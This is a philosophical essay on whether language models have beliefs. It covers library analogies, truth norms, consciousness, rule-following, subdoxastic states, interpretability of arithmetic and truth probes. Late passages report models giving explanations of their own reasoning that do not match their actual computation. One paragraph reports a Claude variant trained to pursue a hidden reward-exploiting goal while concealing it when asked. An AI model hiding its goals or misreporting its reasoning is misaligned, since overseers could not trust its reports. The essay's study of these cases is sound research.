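The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies because they pass on what people already know. A library can contain a great deal of information without having any beliefs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop her idea into bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

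The view that language models are like libraries faces an obvious difficulty, because libraries, unlike models, don't write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer on its behalf by distinguishing two ways words can have meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because she uses it that way. When a photocopier reproduces her page, the word on the copy refers to the poet only because of its connection to what she wrote, and would do so even if the page had blown into the machine by accident. They call this second kind of meaning derivative. If models are like libraries, their output can have only derivative meaning.

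A new sentence can also have derivative meaning. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random, to give "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it has a meaning because the program kept the structure of the original. If a program that picks single words at random produced a sensible sentence, that would be a fluke, like wind blowing sand into the shape of a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models resemble the first program. The models produce intelligible text because they learn from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Their sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of the words and whatever joins those words into a sentence.

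New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody in the training text used it for him. In another example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then uses those names to describe the picture. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

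Someone who thinks models are like libraries might look for another human whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning. But a model without this training could probably do the task well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The model's creators. But suppose two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
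- The user who wrote the prompt. But a program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- Whoever reads the answer. But if frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" before wet nights, people could learn about the weather from them, and the frogs would still not be speaking English.

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these, and they don't claim to have shown that it must fail.

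If models have intentions, the puzzle is solved. On a standard theory of names, which Lederman and Mahowald take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. The model could have done the same with "Marion Starlight". Interpretationists can readily accept that models have intentions, provided that ascribing them explains the model's behaviour well. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. It is far easier to explain this answer by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor than by appealing to the training data and the weights. Ascribing a belief can help even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that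 it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the new names refer to anything. Defenders of the library view can deny this while still allowing that most of a model's text has derivative meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response. It is also unclear when the model settled on Robespierre. One could test this by rerunning the model many times from just after it first wrote "Marion Starlight". If it described Robespierre each time, that would support the idea that the name was for him from the start. If it described Marat in some runs and Danton in others, it would be hard to say that it had intended the name for anyone in particular. So the example gives some support to the claim that models have beliefs and intentions, but the way a model talks about Lu seems to give more.

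### Whether truth is what the states are for

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a different argument in *Are Language Models Rational?*, which works even if a model represents the world accurately. They start by pointing out that we can learn things from objects that know nothing. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. So although models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something also believes it, they argue that it doesn't follow that models have beliefs.

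To find out what else belief requires, Hofweber and colleagues compare it with imagination. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant is representing something false, and there is nothing wrong with that. If he believes that he is the head chef, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers often express this by saying that truth is the norm of belief. The argument then goes as follows:

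1. A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. Whether a state inside a model is defective depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pre-trained model is supposed to capture how likely each token is in its training data, and nothing else.
4. So a state inside it is defective if it makes those probabilities worse, but not simply because it is false.
5. So none of its states are beliefs.

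The argument applies even if the model has built up a detailed picture of the world. Suppose a bridge opened in 1895, but a printing error in an early guidebook has led almost every later text to say 1894. A state that represents the bridge as opening in 1894 would help a pre-trained model predict those texts, so it would be working exactly as it should. A person who had read the same books would have a belief that was reasonable but still faulty, because it was false. Hofweber and colleagues accept that accurate pictures of the world will often help with prediction, but they argue that for a pre-trained model, accuracy is only a means to that end.

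The same argument could also apply to people. If evolution shaped our minds because they helped our ancestors reproduce, one could argue that our mental states are supposed to help us reproduce, and that truth is only a means for us too. A natural answer is that a part can have its own function within a larger purpose. Hearts exist because they helped animals survive, but a heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, certain states in people could have the function of tracking the truth, even if that function developed for the sake of something else. But if this answer works for people, it could also work for some states inside a pre-trained model, provided they are there because they track the truth. This possibility makes step 4 less secure than it looks.

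Hofweber and colleagues limit their argument to models that have only been pre-trained on ordinary text. In fine-tuning, raters can reward a model for being truthful, so that truth becomes one of the aims of its states. Connecting a model to a camera might have a similar effect, because its states would then respond to what is in front of it, as ours do when we see. Developers could also choose the training text for its truth, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument depends on the purpose of the states. The same distinction separates Play-Doh from WD-40. A pre-trained model doesn't acquire beliefs just because people use it to look things up.

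Fine-tuning may not connect a model to the truth as closely as this suggests. Raters can reward only what they think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they may also reward answers for other reasons. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. A pre-trained model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an insult. If raters prefer neutral answers, the fine-tuned model will say something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan concludes that the model is still predicting likely words, except that fine-tuning now favors words that users and raters would approve of.

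This worry is serious for controversial subjects but less so elsewhere. Children learn most of what they know from adults who correct them according to what the adults believe, and we still say that children have beliefs. Developers can also reward a model for passing a code test or getting a sum right, which doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

Flowerman argues for the stronger conclusion that if belief has any norm, even one that is merely part of the concept, then the structure of language models makes them incapable of belief. One way to resist both arguments is to deny that belief has a norm. Fodor and Lepore, who thought we could predict a creature's beliefs without assuming that it is rational, would probably do this.

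### Consciousness and something to lose

Many people would say, more simply, that a chatbot has no beliefs because it isn't conscious. There is a reasonable case for requiring consciousness. A person's belief that birds are cute can become a conscious thought when she sees a sparrow. If nothing in a system could ever become a conscious thought, one might say that the system stores information about birds but that there is no subject who believes it.

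DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that saying a language model believes something suggests that it has the same kind of psychology as a person. When we say that someone believes it is going to rain, we suggest that she has a thought about the weather and a tendency to take an umbrella, and that both depend on what is going on in her brain. DeVita prefers a neutral term and would say that the model is in a "B-state", in which a system takes a query, finds the relevant part of its information and produces an answer along with a degree of certainty from 0 to 1.

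That avoids the misleading suggestion, but it also leaves out much of what makes the idea of belief useful. A B-state relates questions to answers. We can't use it to predict that a coding agent which thinks a file is missing will search for it, ask the user about it or write a new one. DeVita discusses a compromise proposed by David Chalmers. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret and predict its behaviour by treating it as a believer, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. Schwitzgebel's belief* serves a similar purpose. DeVita finds such explanations hollow, because they use psychological words without the psychology. But when we use people's beliefs to predict what they will do, we usually don't mention their experiences either.

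Some researchers study belief in models without first deciding whether the models are conscious. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked whether models "functionally believe" that they are sentient. They asked models of various sizes more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience, then checked the answers using probes. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the probes gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. Requiring consciousness for belief would not be contradictory, but it would mean that no system could ever correctly believe it was not conscious, because it would have to be conscious to believe anything.

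Interpretationists reject the consciousness requirement. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many views, including interpretationism, spiders and fish have beliefs, and that interpretationists don't have to decide whether a creature is conscious before ascribing beliefs to it. The dispute seems to be partly about the word "belief". Two people could agree about everything a chatbot does and everything that happens inside it, but disagree about whether to call any of it belief. Their disagreement matters to someone who wonders whether the chatbot has an inner life, but much less to someone who only wants to predict which year it will give for the bridge.

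Those who accept that belief requires consciousness must still decide whether any model is conscious. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that current ones are not. He considers other possible systems that would give the same output as a language model for every input. He claims that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory of consciousness could count those systems as conscious, and that language models are too similar to them to be treated differently. Theories that tie consciousness to continual learning avoid this problem for humans, who keep learning, but not for current models, whose weights are fixed. If Hoel is right, a system that kept learning might escape his disproof, though that would not show that it was conscious.

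Belief may also require having something to lose by being wrong. If Sydney is wrong that there is beer in the fridge, she goes without. Measuring credence with bets also depends on people caring about the result. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this method doesn't work for language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if they could. They conclude that researchers should look for beliefs in the models' internal states, not that models have none. A person with no use for money would also be hard to test with bets.

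Whether a model has anything to lose by being wrong depends on what counts as a loss. A coding agent that is wrong about which file contains an error will fail to fix the program. If failing to reach a goal is enough, the agent has a stake in being right, while a pre-trained model that only continues text probably doesn't. But if the failure has to feel bad to the agent, this is the consciousness requirement again.

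### Which models the arguments cover

Only one of these arguments, that a model's beliefs would all be about tokens, implies that models don't represent the world outside their text. Shanahan comes close to the same conclusion when he says that their mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Hofweber and colleagues grant that models may represent the world, and deny only that the representations in a pre-trained model are beliefs. The library view and the consciousness requirement are also compatible with models representing the world, since a map can represent a city accurately without believing anything about it.

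The arguments also weaken under different conditions. Shanahan's becomes weaker as developers give a model images, tools or a body. The argument from the norm of truth may not cover models that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness, connected to a camera or trained on text chosen because it is true. The consciousness requirement would exclude every system that isn't conscious, however well it behaved, but no system that is. The library view has no such exception, but it becomes less plausible the better we can explain a model's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. Shanahan's argument and the argument from the norm of truth are therefore strongest against models that have only been pre-trained, which few people use. The chatbots most people use have been fine-tuned, and many can search the web or take in images.

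## Whether following a rule amounts to believing it

Even if some AI systems have beliefs, not everything that guides their behaviour need be a belief. A chatbot may reply in French whenever a user writes in French, without believing anything about which language it ought to use. Philosophers have argued about such cases mainly through an example from chess. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) recalls a chess program's designer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

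The story comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett's review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. Dennett meant it as an objection to the view that believing something requires having a sentence with that content in one's head. Under the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict it, the designer's remark can be justified even if the system contains no such sentence. Dennett also sees no reason to expect formulas from probability theory in hamsters' brains, even if hamsters make decisions in line with the laws of probability.

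### Built-in rules and represented data

Fodor had seemed to rule out the chess case. In the book Dennett was reviewing, Fodor wrote that organisms are special because a representation of the rules they follow helps cause their behavior. Planets move according to Kepler's laws, but nothing in a planet represents those laws, so planets don't believe them. Dennett answered with a case harder to classify. A diving bell makes smaller and smaller corrections until it reaches the depth at which it floats, and presumably it computes nothing. A fish also finds its proper depth, and it isn't obvious that the fish does anything very different.

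By 1987, in *Psychosemantics*, Fodor had a less strict answer. A mind must represent the data its rules work on, but the rules themselves can be built in. A pocket calculator needs states that stand for 7 and 5 before it can add them, but it doesn't need to contain a statement of how to add. A chess program has to represent where the pieces are, but its tendency to move the queen early can be built in. In that case the program has no thought about getting its queen out, and the designer's remark is a loose description of what it does.

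With this answer, Fodor still has to decide what counts as a rule and what counts as data. Chandler describes Dretske's example of a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes to get food. The rat has one internal state that indicates the light and another that goes with wanting food. Nothing in the rat represents that pressing the lever when the light flashes brings food, because training has simply connected the light to the pressing. Most people would still say the rat believes that pressing the lever brings food, and Dretske called this a tacit belief. If Fodor counts this tacit belief as a built-in rule, he has to deny that it is a belief, even though it seems as ordinary as Sydney's belief about the fridge.

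Chandler would say that the chess program tacitly *wants* its queen out early. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about and nothing inside the system represents it. He compares the program to a fungus that tightens a loop around any roundworm that brushes against it. We naturally say that the fungus wants to eat the worm. But the account fits the fungus better than the program. The loop exists because it catches worms, whereas the early queen moves may well be a flaw that nobody designed.

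### Three ways to get the queen out

Cummins agreed with Dennett that it is often useful to describe a system as having information it doesn't explicitly represent, but he doubted that all such descriptions are of the same kind, or that they describe beliefs. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), he worked through several ways a program he called CHESS could come to move its queen too soon.

Cummins first sets aside a case he finds boring. CHESS might contain the rule that in certain circumstances it should adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. The program's text never mentions getting the queen out early, but when CHESS runs, it keeps constructing the goal "Deploy the queen". That goal is an explicit representation, because what counts is what the running system represents. Cummins assumes from then on that CHESS never represents anything of this sort.

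Information can be implicit in the order in which a program does things. Suppose a program that looks for faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if nothing in its memory records this. Now suppose CHESS considers moves with its least valuable pieces first, and goes on to more valuable ones only if it finds nothing acceptable. This order seems suited to keeping the queen at home, but it can fail if CHESS also favours aggressive moves, which suits the later parts of the game. Few opening moves will be aggressive enough, so CHESS will keep going on to consider queen moves much too early.

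Information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house by telling them to take two lefts and a right and stop opposite a blue station wagon. In a sense these directions specify where he lives, and if they lead to the bus depot, the visitor can complain that they are wrong. But no one could work out his address from the directions without following them, either on the streets or on a detailed map. In his chess example, the program CHESS has rather poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents all counter them in much the same way, until CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins thinks it is a mistake to say that either the program or its programmer thinks the queen should come out early; if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

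Finally, the program might contain an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. Cummins denies that even this would be a belief, though it looks like the best case for one. The programmer presumably believed that the queen should come out early, but CHESS only executes the instruction, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. One might object that the computer does represent the instruction, since it is stored on a disk. Cummins replies that it is represented only to the software that reads and runs the program. An engineer could build the same program directly into a circuit, with no written instruction, and CHESS would play exactly as before.

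These differences show up in what CHESS would do in unusual circumstances. If it brings its queen out early because it prefers aggressive moves, changing that preference will keep the queen back. If opponents are drawing the queen out, it should stay back against someone who plays differently. And if CHESS really believed that an early queen wins games, we would expect it to prepare by clearing a path for the queen, and to reconsider after losing often enough. So even someone who judges beliefs purely by their predictive value, as Dennett does, has reason to treat the designer's remark as a rough one, because it predicts ordinary games well but not much beyond them.

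### Cummins's test

Cummins instead proposes that information counts as a belief only if it is represented in the running system, available as a premise in reasoning, and open to evidence. CHESS's record of where the pieces are meets these conditions fairly well. The program can use a bishop's position to evaluate any number of moves, and it updates the record whenever the opponent plays. The instruction about the queen meets none of the conditions. Cummins offers them as necessary conditions, so a state that met all three might still not be a belief.

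He illustrates the difference with a program for diagnosing faults in household appliances. An expert's rule might be:

- (R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in.

Most other people begin with a belief:

- (B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

Someone with (R) checks the plug straight away, while someone with only (B) has to work out that they should. The person with (R) is therefore faster, and the two tend to make different mistakes. Cummins thinks (R) and (B) differ in content, because (R) specifies what to do and (B) specifies how appliances work, whereas AI researchers had usually treated them as two ways of storing the same knowledge. He is willing to call (R) knowledge of what to do if it is in the system's memory, but not if it is only an instruction that the system executes.

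A dispositionalist will object that Cummins assumes representationalism by requiring a representation at all. But CHESS still wouldn't believe that the queen should come out early if belief required only dispositions to draw various conclusions from that claim and to give it up when things go badly. CHESS has neither disposition. It will never advise another player to bring the queen out, and it will go on bringing out its own queen after a thousand losses. So a system can fail Cummins's test because of what it does, whatever is going on inside it.

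### Why some rules must go unstated

One might think that a more sophisticated program would avoid the problem by representing all of its rules. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) explains why none could. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

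The Tortoise accepts premises A and B, and Achilles wants it to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept another premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z without a further premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. More premises will never help, because at some point the Tortoise has to draw a conclusion.

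The same thing happens in a computer. A programmer can store the sentences "It is early in the game" and "If it is early in the game, the queen should come out", but the computer won't derive "The queen should come out" unless some part of the system combines the two. Cummins remarks that AI programmers find this trivial, since they know that putting a rule in memory doesn't execute it.

Believing a principle of logic also differs from following a rule of reasoning. As Gilbert Harman (1984) points out, a logical principle has no exceptions, but the corresponding rule of inference does. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge whenever the kitchen light is on, and that the light is on, it follows from her beliefs that there is beer in the fridge. If she then finds the fridge empty, she should give up one of her premises. The principle doesn't determine which one, so she needs something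 more to decide what to believe.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), generalised the point to all intelligent action. He argued that acting intelligently can't require consulting a rule and then applying it, because people can also consult rules intelligently or stupidly. Consulting a rule intelligently would then require consulting a further rule, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle observed that a boy can learn chess by watching others play. We say the boy knows how to play, he said, if he normally makes the permitted moves, even if he can't state the rules, but not if he can only recite them.

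Dennett had a related worry about sentences in the head. If a representation always needs someone to read it, there must be a reader inside the brain, and another reader inside that one. He thought computers had shown a way out. In a computer, a command to dig goes more or less straight to the shovel, through a great deal of switching, and nobody has to understand it along the way. The switching turns the command into action, a step for which Ryle's opponents would have needed a further rule.

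This argument shows only that any system that reasons must follow some rules it doesn't believe or represent. It doesn't show which ones, so a chess program could still have an explicit belief about its queen. It also doesn't refute Fodor, whose theory needs only a small stock of built-in rules to operate on the inner sentences.

### Plus and quus

So far it has been clear which rule a system follows, and the question has been whether it believes it. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that behaviour may not settle even which rule it is. He imagines someone who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that until now she has been using "plus" for a different operation, which Kripke calls quus:

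x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, the answer that fits her past use is 5. The suggestion that she meant quus is absurd, but every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition.

Kripke raises two objections to the reply that she was always disposed to answer 125, even before anyone asked. First, she has no disposition to add numbers so long that she would die before reading them, although the rule for addition covers those too. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, we say that she is adding badly, not that she is correctly following some other rule, and we can't tell from a list of her dispositions which of her answers are mistakes. The same problem arises for machines, because which of a calculator's odd results count as malfunctions depends on what its designer wanted it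 to do.

An interpretationist will say that addition is a better interpretation because it is simpler than quus, which needs an arbitrary exception at 57. Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is already a fact about which is true. That is a good answer to someone who believes in a hidden fact, but it has less force against Dennett, who thought that having a belief is just fitting the best overall pattern. This view faces a problem only when two equally simple rules fit, and Dennett accepted that in such cases there is no fact of the matter.

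Something like quus is a practical problem with language models. A model that answers every two-digit sum correctly might have learned to add, or it might have memorised the answers and fail on longer sums. Testers can try longer sums, but there will always be some they haven't tried. They can also look inside the model for the mechanism behind its answers, which can show what it would do with untested sums. Kripke's sceptic would rightly say that this only tells them more about the model's dispositions. The mechanism can't show whether an odd answer is a mistake in addition. To decide that, we have to consider what the model was trained to do, or what the user wanted.

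### Information that reasoning can't reach

Cummins's executed rules aren't represented. Other states do seem to represent something, but it would be strange to call them beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls these states subdoxastic. They help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves.

One example is grammar. After seeing a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ordinary speakers can classify new ones very consistently, but they have no idea how they do it. If their brains store the rules of grammar, as Stich supposes for the sake of argument, the speakers have no access to those rules. Another example comes from experiments by Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Some part of the visual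 system must have measured the shift, but people reported only that some dots looked nearer.

In the third case, Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but couldn't say why and generally didn't notice any difference. Stich admits that this case is less clear, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. He suggests that the question would have made them form a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had.

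Stich distinguishes these states from beliefs in two ways. People can usually become conscious of what they believe and report it when asked. Beliefs are also what he calls inferentially integrated, so almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if your brain merely stores the rule and uses it to understand sentences, you won't draw that conclusion. The stored rule leads only to a narrow range of beliefs about what people have said and whether it was grammatical.

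Harman had argued in an earlier book that even retinal stimulation counts as a belief. He thought that perception involves inference all the way from the eye, and that people infer things only from what they believe. Stich accepts that perception may well involve inference, but rejects the idea that inference can draw only on beliefs. He says that if we called all such states beliefs, we would need a new word for the states we used to call beliefs, because they would still differ from the rest in the same two ways.

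That seems the right response, and it is useful for language models, where researchers can find many internal states that help produce an answer. Stich's second condition is also a matter of degree, which suits these models. A state that can lead to only one sort of output is plainly subdoxastic, while a state that the model can use to answer almost any relevant question is much more like a belief. His condition about consciousness is harder to apply, but researchers can ask a model a question and check whether its answer fits what is happening inside it.

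### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how the internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku affect each other and its output. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that when the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it runs two processes in parallel. One works out roughly how large the answer is, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the rough process puts the answer between 88 and 97, say, and the other gives a final 5, the answer has to be 95. The model does not use the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1.

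Part of the second process works like a lookup table. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one component becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers that end in 5. That component carries information about numbers, but nothing suggests that it can do much besides help with sums, so it resembles Stich's stored rules of grammar. Anthropic also found that the model declines to answer factual questions by default, and that a component which responds to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, turns this default off. When the researchers activated the component for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model made up the claim that he plays chess. The component carries something like the information that the name is familiar, but its effect was to make the model answer.

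When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Stich's speakers had no idea how they recognised grammatical sentences, whereas the model gave a clear but wrong explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic quickly. If so, its explanation may reflect a sound belief about how one can add 36 and 59, and be false only as a description of how the model added them.

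The two methods give the same answer to 36 + 59, and to any other sum if both work properly, unlike plus and quus, which give different answers once the numbers are large enough. No set of correct answers could have revealed which method the model was using, so the researchers had to look inside it. Anthropic warns that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what they show may be produced by the tools themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and newer ones may add differently or give a better description of how they do it.

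### The reason given and the reason at work

A model's account of its own choices can go wrong in a similar way, and researchers can learn something about this without examining the model's internals. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one set of problems, the options were drugs, which the prompt rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. The model had to choose the drug with the best outcome for patients over five years. Each drug was better than the other in some respect. Other sets used public policies and software.

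Freedman and Toni then worked out from each model's choices how much weight it gave to each attribute. If *p* is the probability that the model chooses option A, their formula is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each *d* is how many levels better A is than B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is that attribute's weight. β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option is labelled A. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.5 for ease of use, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, two levels better on durability and equal on ease of use. The contributions of 1.5, −2, 1.2 and 0 add up to 0.7, so the model should choose A about 67% of the time. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it counts as the attribute that drove the choice. If the model answers "A. Durability",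 its stated reason doesn't match that attribute.

They estimated the weights from 400 problems in each set and tested them on 100 new ones, varying the order of the attributes and which option was called A. The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the new problems. The attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time. The match rate was no better, at 61.3%, when they asked the model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was.

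Some of the mismatches mean little. When two attributes contribute almost equally, neither clearly decided the choice, and a model that has to name one may easily name the slightly weaker one. Mismatches occurred 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, but only 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

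Still, some of the mismatches are real. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the formula and the model identified different attributes, and removed one of the two from the description. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The formula was therefore a better guide than the model's own account to what would change its choice. But removing the named attribute often changed the choice too, so it would be wrong to treat the stated reasons as mere invention.

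Letting a model reason before it answered usually improved the match between its stated and inferred reasons. The match improved in all three sets of problems for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. It got worse for Ministral-3-14B, though that comparison was between two separately trained versions of the model. The problems were artificial and the models were all fairly small, so larger models might report their own reasons more accurately.

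Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial belief" only in a weak sense, specific to the kind of decision. Even that may claim too much by Cummins's test. A weight of 1.5 for efficacy describes how a model chooses, but the experiment doesn't show that the model represents efficacy as more important than safety, or that it would reconsider if it learned that the efficacy ratings were unreliable. Such a weight may also be a preference rather than a belief. Kripke's problem arises too, since other formulas could fit the same choices. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives and got similar results, which makes the finding more secure but doesn't establish which rule the model follows.

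### Rules that a model can state and revise

All the kinds of inexplicit information Cummins described can occur in systems built on language models. If an agent's software asks for a summary only after the tests have passed, the system has the information that they passed when it starts the summary, even if nothing in the context window mentions the tests. A chatbot that always recommends the first café on a list may recommend good cafés only because the website puts the best ones first. And a chatbot that replies in French to French speakers may be executing a rule that training built into its weights. It would still only be executing the rule even though the weights are stored in a file, since the computer reads that file to run the model, just as other software reads the program for CHESS.

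A developer could instead write "Reply in the user's language" in the model's instructions. The chatbot might behave as before, but the rule would be in the context window, where the model could quote it and reason from it. For example, it could work out what to do when a user writes half in French and half in German.

Suppose an agent plays chess and keeps notes between games, including the claim that bringing the queen out early wins games. When it plays, it moves its pawns to make way for the queen, and when a user asks for advice, it recommends doing the same. After losing five games in which its opponents chase the queen around the board, it writes that the claim was wrong and starts bringing out its knights first. This agent passes every part of Cummins's test, and it is hard to deny that it believed the claim, unless one thinks that no language model believes anything. Cummins noted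 that the distinction between representing a rule and executing it matters when a system has to change its own rules, because it can change only those it represents.

The agent's note has to be a claim about chess for this to work. "Bring the queen out early" is an instruction, and instructions are neither true nor false. A user might tell the agent to bring its queen out early in every game as an experiment. The agent could obey while expecting to lose, as an employee can follow a policy she thinks is foolish. It would then have a belief about what the user wants, but not the belief the rival designer's program seemed to have.

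Being able to state a rule and revise the statement isn't enough for belief either. Someone might convince Claude 3.5 Haiku that it doesn't carry the 1 when it adds, and it would presumably go on adding as before. Evidence can change the rule it states, but that rule doesn't produce its answers, and a conversation can't change the procedure that does. When a model writes out a long sum digit by digit, however, the 1 it carries is part of the text from which it computes the next digit, so changing that 1 should change the answer. Still, written steps may not affect the answer. Anthropic found that when the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it went through the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. The way to tell whether a model uses what it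 has written is to change the text and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

Developers can change the built-in procedures by training the model further, and this training responds to the model's mistakes. But that doesn't make the procedures beliefs, since a reflex can also change in response to its results without becoming one. In Stich's dot-pattern example, people could come to believe that a dot had shifted from being told so, from reading an instrument, or from inferring it from something else they believed. None of this would affect the state in their visual system that measures the shift. Beliefs respond to evidence from almost anywhere, unlike a procedure that changes only when a developer corrects thousands of its outputs.

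A system that fails to state a rule may still believe it. Stich allows that people can have real beliefs that something blocks them from reporting, as psychoanalysts claim. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that score models' answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but researchers found signs of it in the model's internal states. If those states also helped the model work out what a particular scoring system would reward, and changed when the model learned something new about that system, the case for calling them beliefs would be stronger than it is for the explanation about carrying the 1.

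## Whether truth-tracking states inside language models are beliefs

Cummins required a belief to be represented, usable as a premise and open to evidence. Researchers who look for beliefs inside language models usually start with a simpler requirement. Anyone who believes a sentence treats it as true, so a model with beliefs should have an internal state that differs between sentences it treats as true and sentences it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this state as a tag that the model attaches to a sentence, perhaps with a level of confidence, and then uses to generate text. Researchers usually look for it with a probe.

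### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth they already know. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", which gets the label "true", and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", which gets the label "false". The researchers run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last token. The probe receives this list of numbers and the label, but never the sentence itself. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

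p = σ(θ·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels. If we picture the activations as points in a space, θ is a direction in that space, and the further a sentence lies in that direction, the higher the probe's estimate of the probability that it is true. Researchers therefore call this the model's "truth direction".

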